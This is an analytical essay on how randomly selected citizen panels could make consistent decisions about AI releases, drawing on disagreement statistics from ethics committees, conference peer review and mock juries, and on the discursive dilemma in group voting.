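# Keeping decisions consistent when changing panels of randomly selected citizens approve AI releases

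## What the panels would decide, and what consistency means

Sortition means filling a public body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Juries are a familiar example, and citizens' assemblies are a newer one. In a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people, balanced to resemble the population, spends several days or weekends hearing experts, debating a public question and voting on recommendations. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemNext, an organisation that promotes the method. Assemblies usually advise a government, which then decides. Several people have proposed giving such groups a say over advanced AI, which could mean letting them decide whether a company may release a new system.

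In such a scheme, a panel of citizens would judge one AI system, or a short series of them, and then disband. A permanent staff, the secretariat, would first prepare a dossier with the test results, the developer's case, the objections and plain-language background. The panel's release decision would be to approve, approve with conditions, or refuse. Different citizens would judge the next system or series. Two developers with much the same product and safeguards could get opposite decisions because the lottery picked different citizens.

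### Drawing and briefing a panel

Because many people decline to serve, organisers choose a panel in two stages rather than drawing it directly from the whole population. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the process. Organisers first invite a large random sample, and the people who say yes form a pool. A computer program then picks the panel from the pool, subject to quotas. Each quota sets a minimum and a maximum number of members from some group. For example, a panel of 100 might require between 20 and 23 people with a college degree and exactly 50 women. A medium-sized assembly typically has 20 to 30 quotas.

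Two panels chosen under the same quotas will be similar in age, sex and education, but can still differ on anything the quotas leave out, such as trust in technology companies or worry about risk. The program used to select the panels also matters. The widely used ones make each volunteer's chance of selection as equal as the quotas allow, but de Azevedo and Gölz point out that the resulting lottery may contain only a few possible panels, so some volunteers are nearly always selected or left out together. Their own program makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This gives the same result as drawing the required number of names at random until a draw meets the quotas, but is far quicker. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

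They count unpredictability as a virtue because it is hard for outsiders to bribe a panel when they can't predict who will be on it. A scheme for AI releases would ideally have unpredictable members but predictable decisions, and those goals are awkward to combine.

Briefing varies widely between designs. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate gave its 150 members seven long weekends. Some of the AI proposals allow two weeks in total, while another sets aside three months for training before members start work.

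### What people have proposed for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told the US Congress that AI needed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration. In Fortune (2023), the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Taiwan's Audrey Tang objected that neither witness had mentioned the public, and argued for involving citizens picked at random.

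In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne sketches the closest proposal to a system of release panels. Parallel juries would each handle one topic (safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, or the global commons), a "meta-jury" would resolve conflicts between juries on different topics, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. Vergne offers no rule for what happens when this year's safety jury disagrees with last year's, and does not require later juries to consult the ledger.

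A much longer design, from 2023, describes an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, or AIRA. Its General Assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries, who would meet for two weeks of seven-hour days and then all leave. The designers considered replacing members in stages but rejected it so that everybody would serve equally long. They anticipated the objection that each new assembly would start from nothing, and answered that the first week gives members time to learn and that the experts carry over from one session to the next. Knowledge of earlier sessions would then lie with the experts, who have no vote and are nominated by companies, research institutes and universities. Advisers and staff in that position can acquire a good deal of influence.

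AIRA's assembly would write the rules by a two-thirds vote, but it would not approve products either. A committee of 25 would declare companies compliant or punish them. The assembly would confirm the committee's members, but they would not be chosen by lottery, because the designers thought this work needed expertise and speed. A different set of three arbitrators would hear each dispute, so the problem of changing decision-makers would arise there too.

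*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Only companies that train their models on one of the three could win federal contracts. Later councils would be entirely free to keep, amend or replace what earlier ones chose.

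Landemore's recent proposals concern the principles of AI governance and the pace of AI development. In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggested a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, followed by online deliberation and then citizens' assemblies that could overrule the earlier rounds. A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) called for a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to govern how fast the most advanced systems develop.

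It is debatable whether citizens should decide individual releases at all, because assemblies suit some jobs in AI oversight better than others. They are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, since these questions concern goals and benefit from slow discussion. They can also review whether institutions kept within the agreed norms. They are less suited to working out why a system misbehaved, because that requires specialists who can act quickly, and sharing the technical details with a hundred people could be dangerous. For emergencies, citizens could set limits in advance and officials could act within them.

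A release decision falls on both sides of this division. It is partly a technical finding (can the model break into a hospital's network, and do the safeguards stop it?) and partly a value judgement (is the remaining risk worth the benefit?). Pop Stefanija and Heyman describe citizen juries on AI ethics in which non-experts grapple with value trade-offs, so juries have at least tried the second part. Specialists should settle the technical part in the dossier, stating their uncertainty, and the panel should answer the rest. Panels that revisit the technical questions will disagree for reasons that have little to do with what the public wants.

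None of these schemes is in operation. News reports up to early December 2026 show no body of randomly chosen citizens that approves AI releases. DemNext says it has no active project on AI governance. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international talks. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make the important choices in private. A panel would also need a legal or commercial way to enforce a refusal because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) stresses, no single organisation controls the whole chain from the model and the computing power to the finished application, and the chain crosses borders.

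### Three releases as a running example

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said it did so because AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that wider use of such models would need safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training, and in November it published the weights, the files that let others run the model on their own machines. The companies made all these decisions themselves,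 without a panel of citizens.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company went from a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public version in under three months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had at first thought the model too dangerous to release. If a different panel had ruled each time, with one refusing in April and another approving in June, reporters would have asked whether the danger had changed or only the people deciding. The October panel would also have faced an earlier decision, because Moonshot had already published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* described as scoring close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks.

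### Four meanings of consistency

People who call such panels inconsistent may have quite different complaints in mind.

The narrowest complaint is that panels give different answers on the same dossier. For example, two panels in separate rooms might receive the April dossier on Mythos Preview, and one might approve the release while the other refuses it, though only the people and their conversation differed. The chance of this happening is the disagreement rate. An organiser can measure it directly only by experiment, because normally each dossier goes to one panel. Disagreement is harder to count when panels approve with conditions. If one panel demands identity checks for users and the other demands a filter on questions about biology, they have hardly agreed, even though both approved.

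The more common complaint is that panels decide similar cases differently, which depends on what counts as similar. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 belong to the same class of model, so refusing the first and then approving the second looks arbitrary unless the difference in their safeguards counts. Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are harder to compare. Both companies tried to limit help with hacking, but Anthropic put controls around a model that it runs itself, while Moonshot left material out of training and then published the weights, which it cannot recall. A panel could reasonably treat the two as similar products or as very different ones. Nobody can tell whether a scheme's panels are treating similar cases alike until its rules specify which features count.

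Panels can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose two panels refuse Fable 5, one because it might help hackers and the other because it might put translators out of work. A tally of outcomes would count these decisions as consistent. But the developer has learned little, because if it strengthens the safeguards against hacking and reapplies, it may face a panel that cares about translators. Conversely, two panels can agree that hacking is the decisive issue but reach different decisions because they interpret the same test results differently.

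People also want panels to reach correct answers, and they easily confuse this with the other wishes. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, study how large a random panel must be to limit the chance of an "outlier", a panel whose decision falls far from the best one. They consider dividing a public budget and choosing where to put a facility, where the population's own preferences can define "best". A panel deciding on an AI release has no such standard on the day it decides. Whether the safeguards will hold has a right answer, but it may take months of use to reveal it, and whether the benefit justifies the risk may have no single right answer.

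Panels can be consistently wrong. A policy of refusing every release, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Or suppose a dossier omits the one test that a model failed, and 95 out of 100 panels would approve the model after reading it. Two panels picked at random would disagree less than one time in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095), but 95% of panels would make the same mistake. This is a realistic danger because panels that share a dossier, a set of experts and a public mood will share their errors.

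When a question has one right answer, the rate at which panels disagree sets a minimum for their error rate but no maximum. If two panels disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of mistaken panels is at least half the disagreement rate. For example, if panels disagree 30% of the time, at least 15% of them are wrong.

### Why inconsistency matters, and when a different answer is right

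Developers have the most direct grievance. A company can lose a year of sales while a rival with equivalent safeguards goes to market, just because different citizens happened to be drawn for its panel. Inconsistent decisions also harm safety. Companies choose their safeguards long before a panel meets (Anthropic planned to refine its new ones on a less risky model first), and they have less reason to pay for better ones if approval depends mainly on who is on the panel.

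Companies would also learn to time their applications. Under a rotation like AIRA's, with a new assembly every session, a developer that heard the current members were sceptical could wait for the next one. Resubmission is a worse problem, because it can make the whole scheme permissive even when every panel is cautious. If each panel independently has a 30% chance of approving a given system, and the developer may bring the unchanged system back to a new panel after each refusal, its chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, after three attempts and 83% after five.

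Public trust would suffer for a related reason. Austin asks that any governance structure for AI be representative, transparent and accountable. A panel can be representative and still be hard to hold to account if nobody can explain why it refused one system when an earlier panel approved a nearly identical one. Rival companies need that explanation too. Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI companies to a "stag hunt", a game in which each hunter will hold position so long as the others seem likely to do the same. They argue that the players need assurance, and that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge by the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot provide it. Panels might do better, but a company that accepts a refusal wants to know that its competitor would have been refused too, and it cannot know this if panels decide inconsistently.

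Still, a designer should not aim for as much consistency as possible, because the point of drawing new people is to hear new judgement. A panel that must repeat its predecessors' answer is only confirming what other citizens once thought about an older system, probably on thinner evidence. Landemore similarly wants slower rounds of her worldwide consultation to be able to replace the results of the quick first round before they become fixed. If half of all possible panels would refuse a system, the public is divided about it, and a rule that makes every panel reach the same decision conceals that division.

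So some changes of answer are legitimate. New evidence is the easiest reason to accept. For example, if outside testers find a way round Fable 5's safeguards, a panel might refuse the next model that relies on them. The risk can also change while the product stays the same. In April Anthropic expected that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. Once comparable models are free to download, refusing one more prevents less harm. Such a model also becomes less dangerous once hospitals and banks have repaired the flaws it can find. Both changes favour approval, but other changes could favour refusal, such as criminals proving quicker than defenders at using the tools. Frazier's plan allows for this sort of change by letting the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reconvene the council when advances in capability make a constitution inadequate.

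A change in public values is also a legitimate reason for panels to decide differently, and it is the hardest to verify. People may come to care more about jobs, or grow used to a risk that once alarmed them, and randomly selected panels ought to reflect that. But one panel's vote cannot show whether the public has changed or the lottery happened to pick people who worry more about jobs than the last panel's members did. To tell the difference, the organisers would need other evidence, such as a survey repeated over the years or the decisions of several panels that heard the same case.

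## Estimating how often two panels would disagree

A designer can make a first estimate of the disagreement rate before any panel meets. The estimate depends on how evenly the public would split after hearing the evidence and how many citizens sit on a panel.

### The formula

Suppose that a share p of all citizens would vote to approve a release once they had heard the evidence. A lottery picks n of them, each votes independently, and a simple majority decides. The number of votes for approval then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance P that the panel approves is the sum of the chances of every count above half:

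P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Two panels disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, which has probability P(1 − P), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. The disagreement rate is therefore 2P(1 − P). It is zero when every panel would make the same decision, and it peaks at 50% when a panel is equally likely to approve or refuse.

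Panel size matters mainly when the public is closely split. If 55% of informed citizens would approve a release, a panel of 25 approves it with probability 0.694, so two such panels disagree 42.5% of the time. With panels of 101, the probability of approval rises to 0.844 and the disagreement rate falls to about 26%. With panels of 501, the probability is 0.988 and the rate is 2.4%. France's climate convention had 150 members, and at about that size the rate would be 19%. If 70% of citizens would approve, two panels of 25 disagree only 3.4% of the time, and two panels of 101 disagree less than once in 10,000.

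The voting rule determines which releases count as close. Under a two-thirds rule like the one in AIRA's assembly, almost every panel of 101 would refuse a release that 55% of citizens favour. Panels would disagree most often about releases that about two-thirds of citizens favour.

The formula also ignores quotas, which make panels' decisions more alike only if the traits they balance predict votes. Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, showed a videotaped trial about a toxic building material to 1,042 adults eligible for jury service near Chicago. Ten background characteristics, including age, sex, race, income and education, together explained 5.4% of the variation in which side people favoured. If the traits balanced by quotas explained that much of the variation in votes on AI releases, the quotas would cut the disagreement rate for panels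 of 101 from about 26% to about 25%. One question about whether people who sue usually get too much or too little money explained more, 6.9%. A quota on attitudes to technology companies might therefore reduce disagreement more than another demographic quota would, though still not by much.

### Influences shared within a panel

The assumption of independent votes is the weakest part of the calculation. Members of a panel spend days together with the same facilitator, hear the same witnesses answer questions, and may follow the same forceful member. These influences push many votes in one panel the same way, while the next panel has a different facilitator and a different forceful member. A misleading dossier, by contrast, changes p for every panel.

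Statisticians describe the tendency of a panel's members to vote alike by ρ, the correlation between two members' votes. In a panel of n members, this correlation multiplies the variance of the number of approving votes by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Even a correlation that is hard to notice in the room can therefore have a large effect. If each member approves with probability p = 0.55, two members vote alike 50.5% of the time when their votes are independent and 53% of the time when ρ = 0.05. But in a panel of 101, that correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6, which raises the standard deviation from 5 votes to about 12. The average number of approving votes is between 55 and 56, and approval requires 51, so a swing of 12 votes toward rejection is often enough to reverse the result. The chance of approval falls from 0.84 to about 0.66, and the disagreement rate rises from 26% to 45%.

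| Members | 55% would approve, independent votes | 55% would approve, ρ = 0.05 | 70% would approve, independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42.5% | 46% | 3.4% |
| 101 | 26% | 45% | below 0.01% |
| 501 | 2.4% | 44% | effectively 0 |

(The column for ρ = 0.05 uses the normal approximation to the binomial.)

Larger panels alone do not solve this. However large n is, a panel with shared influences is no more reliable than one of 1/ρ independent citizens, which here means 20. Going from 101 members to 501 costs five times as much and reduces disagreement by one percentage point. Even when 70% of citizens would approve a release, shared influences with ρ = 0.05 would lead two panels of 101 to disagree about it between 5% and 10% of the time.

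Limiting how far any one influence reaches helps more. Suppose the 101 members sit at tables of about eight, each with its own facilitator, and no influence spreads between tables. The factor is then 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, and the disagreement rate is about 31%. In practice some influence would spread through the plenary sessions, so the true rate would be between 31% and 45%.

The value of 0.05 is illustrative because nobody has measured ρ for panels on AI. Research on academic peer review suggests that people who discuss a case converge. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites a study in which disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10% after authors replied to them. It also cites a large randomised trial that found no evidence that whoever opened the discussion influenced the outcome. Panel members may be adjusting to each other more than following a leader, in which case replacing a forceful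 member would not remove the correlation.

### Ethics committees that reviewed the same study

Research ethics committees decide whether a study on people may go ahead. Like release panels, they weigh risk against benefit and can approve, ask for changes or refuse. England's Health Research Authority coordinates 67 of them. A few times a year it sends the same real application to about twenty committees and compares their minutes, an exercise it calls Shared Ethical Debate.

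Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave provisional opinions, meaning they wanted changes before they would approve, and six gave unfavourable ones. In the other, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen gave provisional opinions and five gave unfavourable ones.

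The disagreement rate is the share of committee pairs that reached different decisions. The 15 committees in the first exercise form 105 pairs. In 54 of these (9 × 6), one committee's decision was provisional and the other's was unfavourable, so the rate is 51%. In the second exercise, 75 of 190 pairs disagreed, or 39%. The 51% exceeds the formula's ceiling of 50% only because the sample is small. With 15 committees, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 50%.

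In a more realistic test, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent 12 committees the same plan for a trial called WHEAT, which would compare pausing and continuing milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. The committee members did not know that other committees had the same application. Nine committees eventually approved it and three refused, so 27 of 66 pairs disagreed, or 41%. All three refused because babies would join the trial unless their parents opted out. One committee called this recruitment without consent, while others accepted it, some after asking for better records of what parents had decided. No committee objected to collecting the data from electronic patient records. The committees disagreed about a value judgement, which is also the part of a release decision that citizens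 make.

The rate of disagreement depends heavily on when one counts the decisions. After the first round, one committee had refused and eleven had asked for written answers, so only 17% of pairs differed. Trace and Kolstoe, who coded the same minutes, counted one of the eleven as an outright approval. Disagreement increased after the researchers replied. Shared Ethical Debate does not include researchers' replies, so its provisional opinions could have become either approvals or refusals. An audit of release panels should therefore count final decisions, made after the developer has answered.

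Australian researchers repeated the exercise with a mock request to reuse data from an old clinical trial (McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren, 2025, *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*). They gave some committees a version in which the trial's participants had agreed to future uses, and others a version that did not mention future uses. With three possible outcomes, the disagreement rate becomes 1 minus the sum of the outcomes' squared probabilities, and its maximum rises to 67%.

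| Application | Committees | Decisions | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| WHEAT, final decision | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |
| Data reuse, participants had agreed | 6 | 2 approved, 2 wanted revisions, 2 rejected | 80% |
| Data reuse, consent not mentioned | 12 | 10 wanted revisions, 2 rejected | 30% |

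Nobody should put much weight on the 80%, which comes from six committees.

Committees agreed even less about their reasons. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in the minutes into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees raised it. Each committee's score was the share of its themes that were top themes. The averages were 0.23 for herbal medicine, 0.35 for sleep boxes and 0.32 for WHEAT. In the herbal medicine exercise, on average, more than three-quarters of the themes a committee raised were ones that most other committees had not raised. Only one committee across the three exercises scored above 0.5.

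These committees differ from lottery panels in some ways that could make panels disagree more and others that could make them disagree less. The committees have up to 18 members, some of them experts, who keep serving together, so part of the disagreement may come from the habits of particular committees. New panels would lack both those habits and the committees' experience. The English committees handle about six applications in a four-hour meeting, whereas a panel would have days for one. Participation was also voluntary, and only 27 of the 88 committees that the authority approached for WHEAT agreed, while 18 of 188 in Australia returned their records. Each exercise used a single application, and Trace and Kolstoe warn that a contentious one produces more inconsistency, so a rate of 40% or 50% on herbal medicine can't be taken as the average.

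### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured how often two committees disagreed on average. They picked a tenth of the submitted papers at random and had two separate committees review each one.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment and reported it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, found a split on 203 of 882 papers in 2021, or 23%. The 882 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the rate is 27%.

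Because the conference rejects most papers, its rates look misleadingly good next to those of the ethics committees. Each conference committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees that accepted the same share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them, so careful review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. Each committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted.

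The problem is worse when approvals are rare. One set of committees gave 29 papers one of the conference's top honours and the other gave 25, but they agreed on only three. They still disagreed on just 5.8% of papers, because neither set honoured most of them. Similarly, one set flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers on both lists. If release panels approve or refuse nearly everything, their organisers must compare the disagreement rate with the rate expected by chance, or the scheme will look far more consistent than it is.

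Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the committees had differed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real dispute. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one was right. In some cases one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. A good dossier can largely prevent such disagreements, since every panel would read about the same flaw, but it can do little about borderline cases.

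Duplicate panels are expensive, but the evidence suggests that how united a panel is doesn't reliably show whether a second panel would agree with it. In 24 cases, both NeurIPS committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Huang estimated the disagreement rate from ordinary review scores alone and got 20–25% for another conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025. But when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9%, while the actual rate, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%. One reason for the underestimate is that reviewers converge when they talk, and the method counts their agreement as evidence of the paper's quality.

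The experiment also helps in measuring how often panels give the same reasons. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, went through the 2021 reviews claim by claim and found that the other committee raised only 34.3% of the points that a reviewer made. The measured overlap also depended on how broad the categories were. When they sorted checkable points into 50 broad categories, 22% of a reviewer's points matched a category raised by another reviewer of the same paper, but 12% matched a category raised by a reviewer of a different paper, because the categories were so broad. With 6,000 narrow categories, the figures were 2% and 0.1%. Trace and Kolstoe's scores are not corrected for this chance overlap, so part of the gap between 0.23 and 0.35 may come from how finely the themes were divided. An auditor can avoid this problem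 by subtracting the overlap between panels that heard different dossiers.

Conference committees are an imperfect model of a lottery panel because they usually consist of three or four expert reviewers, and a chair recommends the decision. The formula would predict less disagreement between panels of a hundred citizens who voted independently. Still, NeurIPS committees disagreed often despite their expertise and written guidance.

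### Mock juries and parallel citizens' juries

Mock jurors are much more like the members of a lottery panel. Diamond and colleagues showed a trial to 1,042 participants, then put 720 of them into 120 six-person juries. The researchers had deliberately made it unclear who was to blame, and before deliberation 51% of people favoured the plaintiff, an injured plasterer. At that level of support, even two panels of 501 independent voters would disagree about 44% of the time.

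Juries that found for the plasterer also set an amount of money. For lost wages and medical bills, where experts had given figures in evidence, the standard deviation of the jury awards was 78% of the average award. For pain and suffering, where jurors had no figures to go on, it was 147%. (Both numbers come from only 24 juries.)

Deliberation did little to make the amounts more consistent. For pain and suffering, individual jurors' awards had varied by 179% of the average, so juries seemed somewhat more consistent than their members. But juries also awarded more, and in dollars their awards varied more than individual jurors' had. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied punitive damages, which are meant to punish, and concluded that deliberation made erratic awards even more erratic. They attribute this to arguments for a higher sum being more persuasive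 than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also increased the differences between juries when they rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, because it raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

Real cases show similar gaps. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against BMW, heard by the same judge in the same Alabama court. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. In experiments with more than 600 mock juries, people largely agreed on how badly a defendant had behaved but awarded unpredictable sums. A panel that can invent its own conditions for a release, such as a cap on users or a delay in months, has a task much like choosing a sum.

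Mock jurors face no real consequences, and in Diamond and colleagues' study they watched a video of about two and a half hours. A release panel would take longer and know that its decision counted. These differences may make its members more careful, but the longer process also gives shared influences more time to affect them.

Parallel citizens' juries should provide the best evidence, but there is little of it. Researchers have held three juries on onshore wind farms, but in places with different local circumstances. Others have put the same questions about experts and policymaking to citizens in five European countries. If such groups reach different conclusions, the cause could as easily be differences between the places as the random selection of members. A test that isolated the effect of random selection would draw every panel from the same population and give them all the same dossier.

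### Running a repeat-case audit

The organisers of a scheme for AI releases can run that test on their own panels, starting by choosing the dossiers. They can use a random sample of past and current dossiers to estimate the average disagreement rate, and deliberately close cases to see how high it can go. They should also include a few pairs of dossiers that differ in one respect, such as the strength of a safeguard, because agreement between panels is worth little if they do not respond to better safeguards. Diamond and colleagues similarly varied the strength of the evidence in their trial, and 45.6% of jurors favoured the plaintiff when it was weak, compared with 56.5% when it was stronger.

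The number of panels is a harder problem. With two panels per dossier, measuring a disagreement rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 dossiers and 160 panels, which is not feasible for a scheme that decides a few releases a year. Running five panels on one dossier is feasible but gives limited evidence. If each panel were as likely to refuse as to approve, all five would still agree 6% of the time. If the true rate of disagreement between two panels were 18%, all five would agree 59% of the time. A unanimous result therefore makes the worst case unlikely but leaves considerable inconsistency possible.

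Organisers can learn more from the same panels by recording the votes as well as the decisions. Suppose five panels of 100 hear the same dossier and cast 45, 52, 58, 60 and 66 votes for approval. Four approve and one refuses, so 4 of the 10 pairs disagree. Average support is 56%. If votes were independent, the counts should have a standard deviation of about 5, but the actual figure is 8. The variance is therefore 2.6 times what chance alone would give, and solving 1 + 99ρ = 2.6 puts ρ at about 0.016. Five panels are too few to rule out a true value of zero, but repeating the calculation over several dossiers would narrow the range. Secret votes before and after discussion would show how much of the spread arises during discussion. If each team of facilitators also runs more than one panel on a dossier, organisers can check whether panels with the same team agree more often.

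The organisers should draw all the panels from the same pool by the same lottery, with no members in common, since shared members would make the panels look more consistent than they are. They should also assign facilitators at random and give every panel the same witnesses or recordings.

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. Gale and colleagues point out that a committee in a known exercise may examine the application unusually hard or hardly at all, and Trace and Kolstoe saw signs of both. For WHEAT, the authority asked committee chairs in advance whether they would accept a disguised application at some point. It chose committees with different administrators so that staff were less likely to notice, and when four coordinators noticed anyway, it told them about the exercise. The researchers also standardised their written answers. Release panels could use a similar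 arrangement, in which every member learns at the start that some dossiers go to several panels, but not which ones. A well-known model will be hard to disguise, and members who recognise an old case may remember how it ended.

The developer is another source of leaks. At NeurIPS, authors knew they had two sets of reviewers, and in 50 cases they replied only to the set that had given higher scores. In an audit, the developer should answer all questions once, and every panel should receive all the answers.

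When two panels review a live application, the organisers must settle beforehand whose decision counts. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw, and so took 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected. The same rule would make it easier for AI releases to win approval. Drawing lots in advance to choose one binding panel would not change the standard. Using the majority decision of three panels would make outcomes only somewhat more consistent. If each panel approves with probability 0.66, two sets of three would still disagree 39% of the time, compared with 45% for two single panels.

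Organisers still have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Trace and Kolstoe leave the acceptable level for ethics committees as an open question, and a single figure for all releases would make little sense. A more useful standard is the rate the formula predicts if panel members vote independently. If average support across the panels is 55%, panels of 101 would disagree 26% of the time by chance alone, so a rate near that is no sign of bad facilitation or a bad dossier. If support is 70%, they should almost never disagree, and even a rate of 10% would warrant investigation. Organisers can therefore limit how far disagreement exceeds the predicted rate, and handle close cases in other ways, such as convening a second panel.

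The limit on disagreement should also depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence argue that, since reviewers will make errors anyway, some variation may be better than repeating the same error, because then no type of paper is always rejected. This argument works for refusals, which a later panel can correct. It also applies to some extent to a model like Fable 5, which its developer runs itself and can withdraw. It fails for published weights like those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can recall after a mistaken approval. For such releases, the scheme should allow less disagreement and could require a second panel whenever the first approves by a narrow margin.

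## Choosing the questions the panel votes on

A panel can contradict itself even when every member reasons consistently. Suppose a panel of 25 must approve a release if (a) the safeguards are adequate and (b) the benefits justify the remaining risk, and must otherwise refuse it. After hearing the evidence, the members hold these views:

| Members | (a) Safeguards adequate? | (b) Benefits justify the risk? | Approve? |
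|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 17–8 | yes, 17–8 | no, 16–9 |

Each group of members answers consistently, but the majority answers contradict each other. The panel accepts both conditions, which together require approval, yet votes to refuse. If the organisers hold votes only on the two conditions, the developer may release the system, but if they ask only whether to approve it, the same 25 people refuse.

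### The discursive dilemma

*Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) describes this problem in courts where several judges sit together. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons. It arises here because only nine members belong to both majorities of 17.

List and Pettit prove that no change of voting rule can remove the problem without a sacrifice somewhere else. They look for a rule that turns the members' answers into answers for the group and meets three conditions:

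- It works for every combination of views that members might hold, provided each member's own views are consistent (universal domain).
- It counts all members equally (anonymity).
- It treats all questions alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on how members answered that question, and the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer (systematicity).

They also want the group to answer every question, never contradict itself, and accept whatever follows from its other answers, but no rule can meet all of these requirements.

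For example, suppose that on a panel of 25, 12 members accept both conditions, one accepts only (a), one accepts only (b), and 11 accept neither. Exactly 13 members then support each of three statements: that (a) holds, that (b) holds, and that the two do not both hold. A rule that treats all members alike and all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Either result is contradictory. The three statements cannot all be true, and rejecting the third means accepting that both conditions hold, although the panel has rejected each one.

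### Voting on the outcome or on each condition

If the panel votes only on the outcome, the 16 members who oppose the release prevail, but later panels get very little guidance. Eight members refused because of the safeguards and eight because of the benefits, and a majority disagreed with each of those reasons, so the developer cannot tell what to fix. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a judge who recites all the facts of each case and then announces who wins. This judge can hardly be inconsistent, since no two cases have identical facts, but nobody can use the decisions to predict the next one. A register that listed approvals and refusals without reasons would have the same defect.

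Outcome votes can also leave a record that supports opposite rulings in later cases. Easterbrook (1982), in *Ways of Criticizing the Court*, describes a 1949 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether federal courts could hear certain lawsuits by residents of Washington, DC. The justices rejected one possible ground for allowing the lawsuit by 7 to 2 and the other by 6 to 3. They still allowed it by 5 to 4, because the two who accepted the first ground and the three who accepted the second all voted to allow it. Easterbrook asks what precedent would require in the next such lawsuit.

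Voting on each condition gives later panels two findings to use. A panel considering another model with the same safeguards can start from the 17–8 vote that they were adequate. How useful this is depends on which findings count as precedent. In most American courts, only statements necessary to the outcome count, so if a panel refused a release because of its safeguards, its answer about benefits would not count. Some courts instead count every issue that a decision expressly resolves. Tyler (2023), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, found that one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, became more likely to follow its precedents in disputes over which statements count after it adopted the broader rule. This evidence comes from one court of professional judges, but it suggests that a scheme's rules should state in advance that every answer on the list counts.

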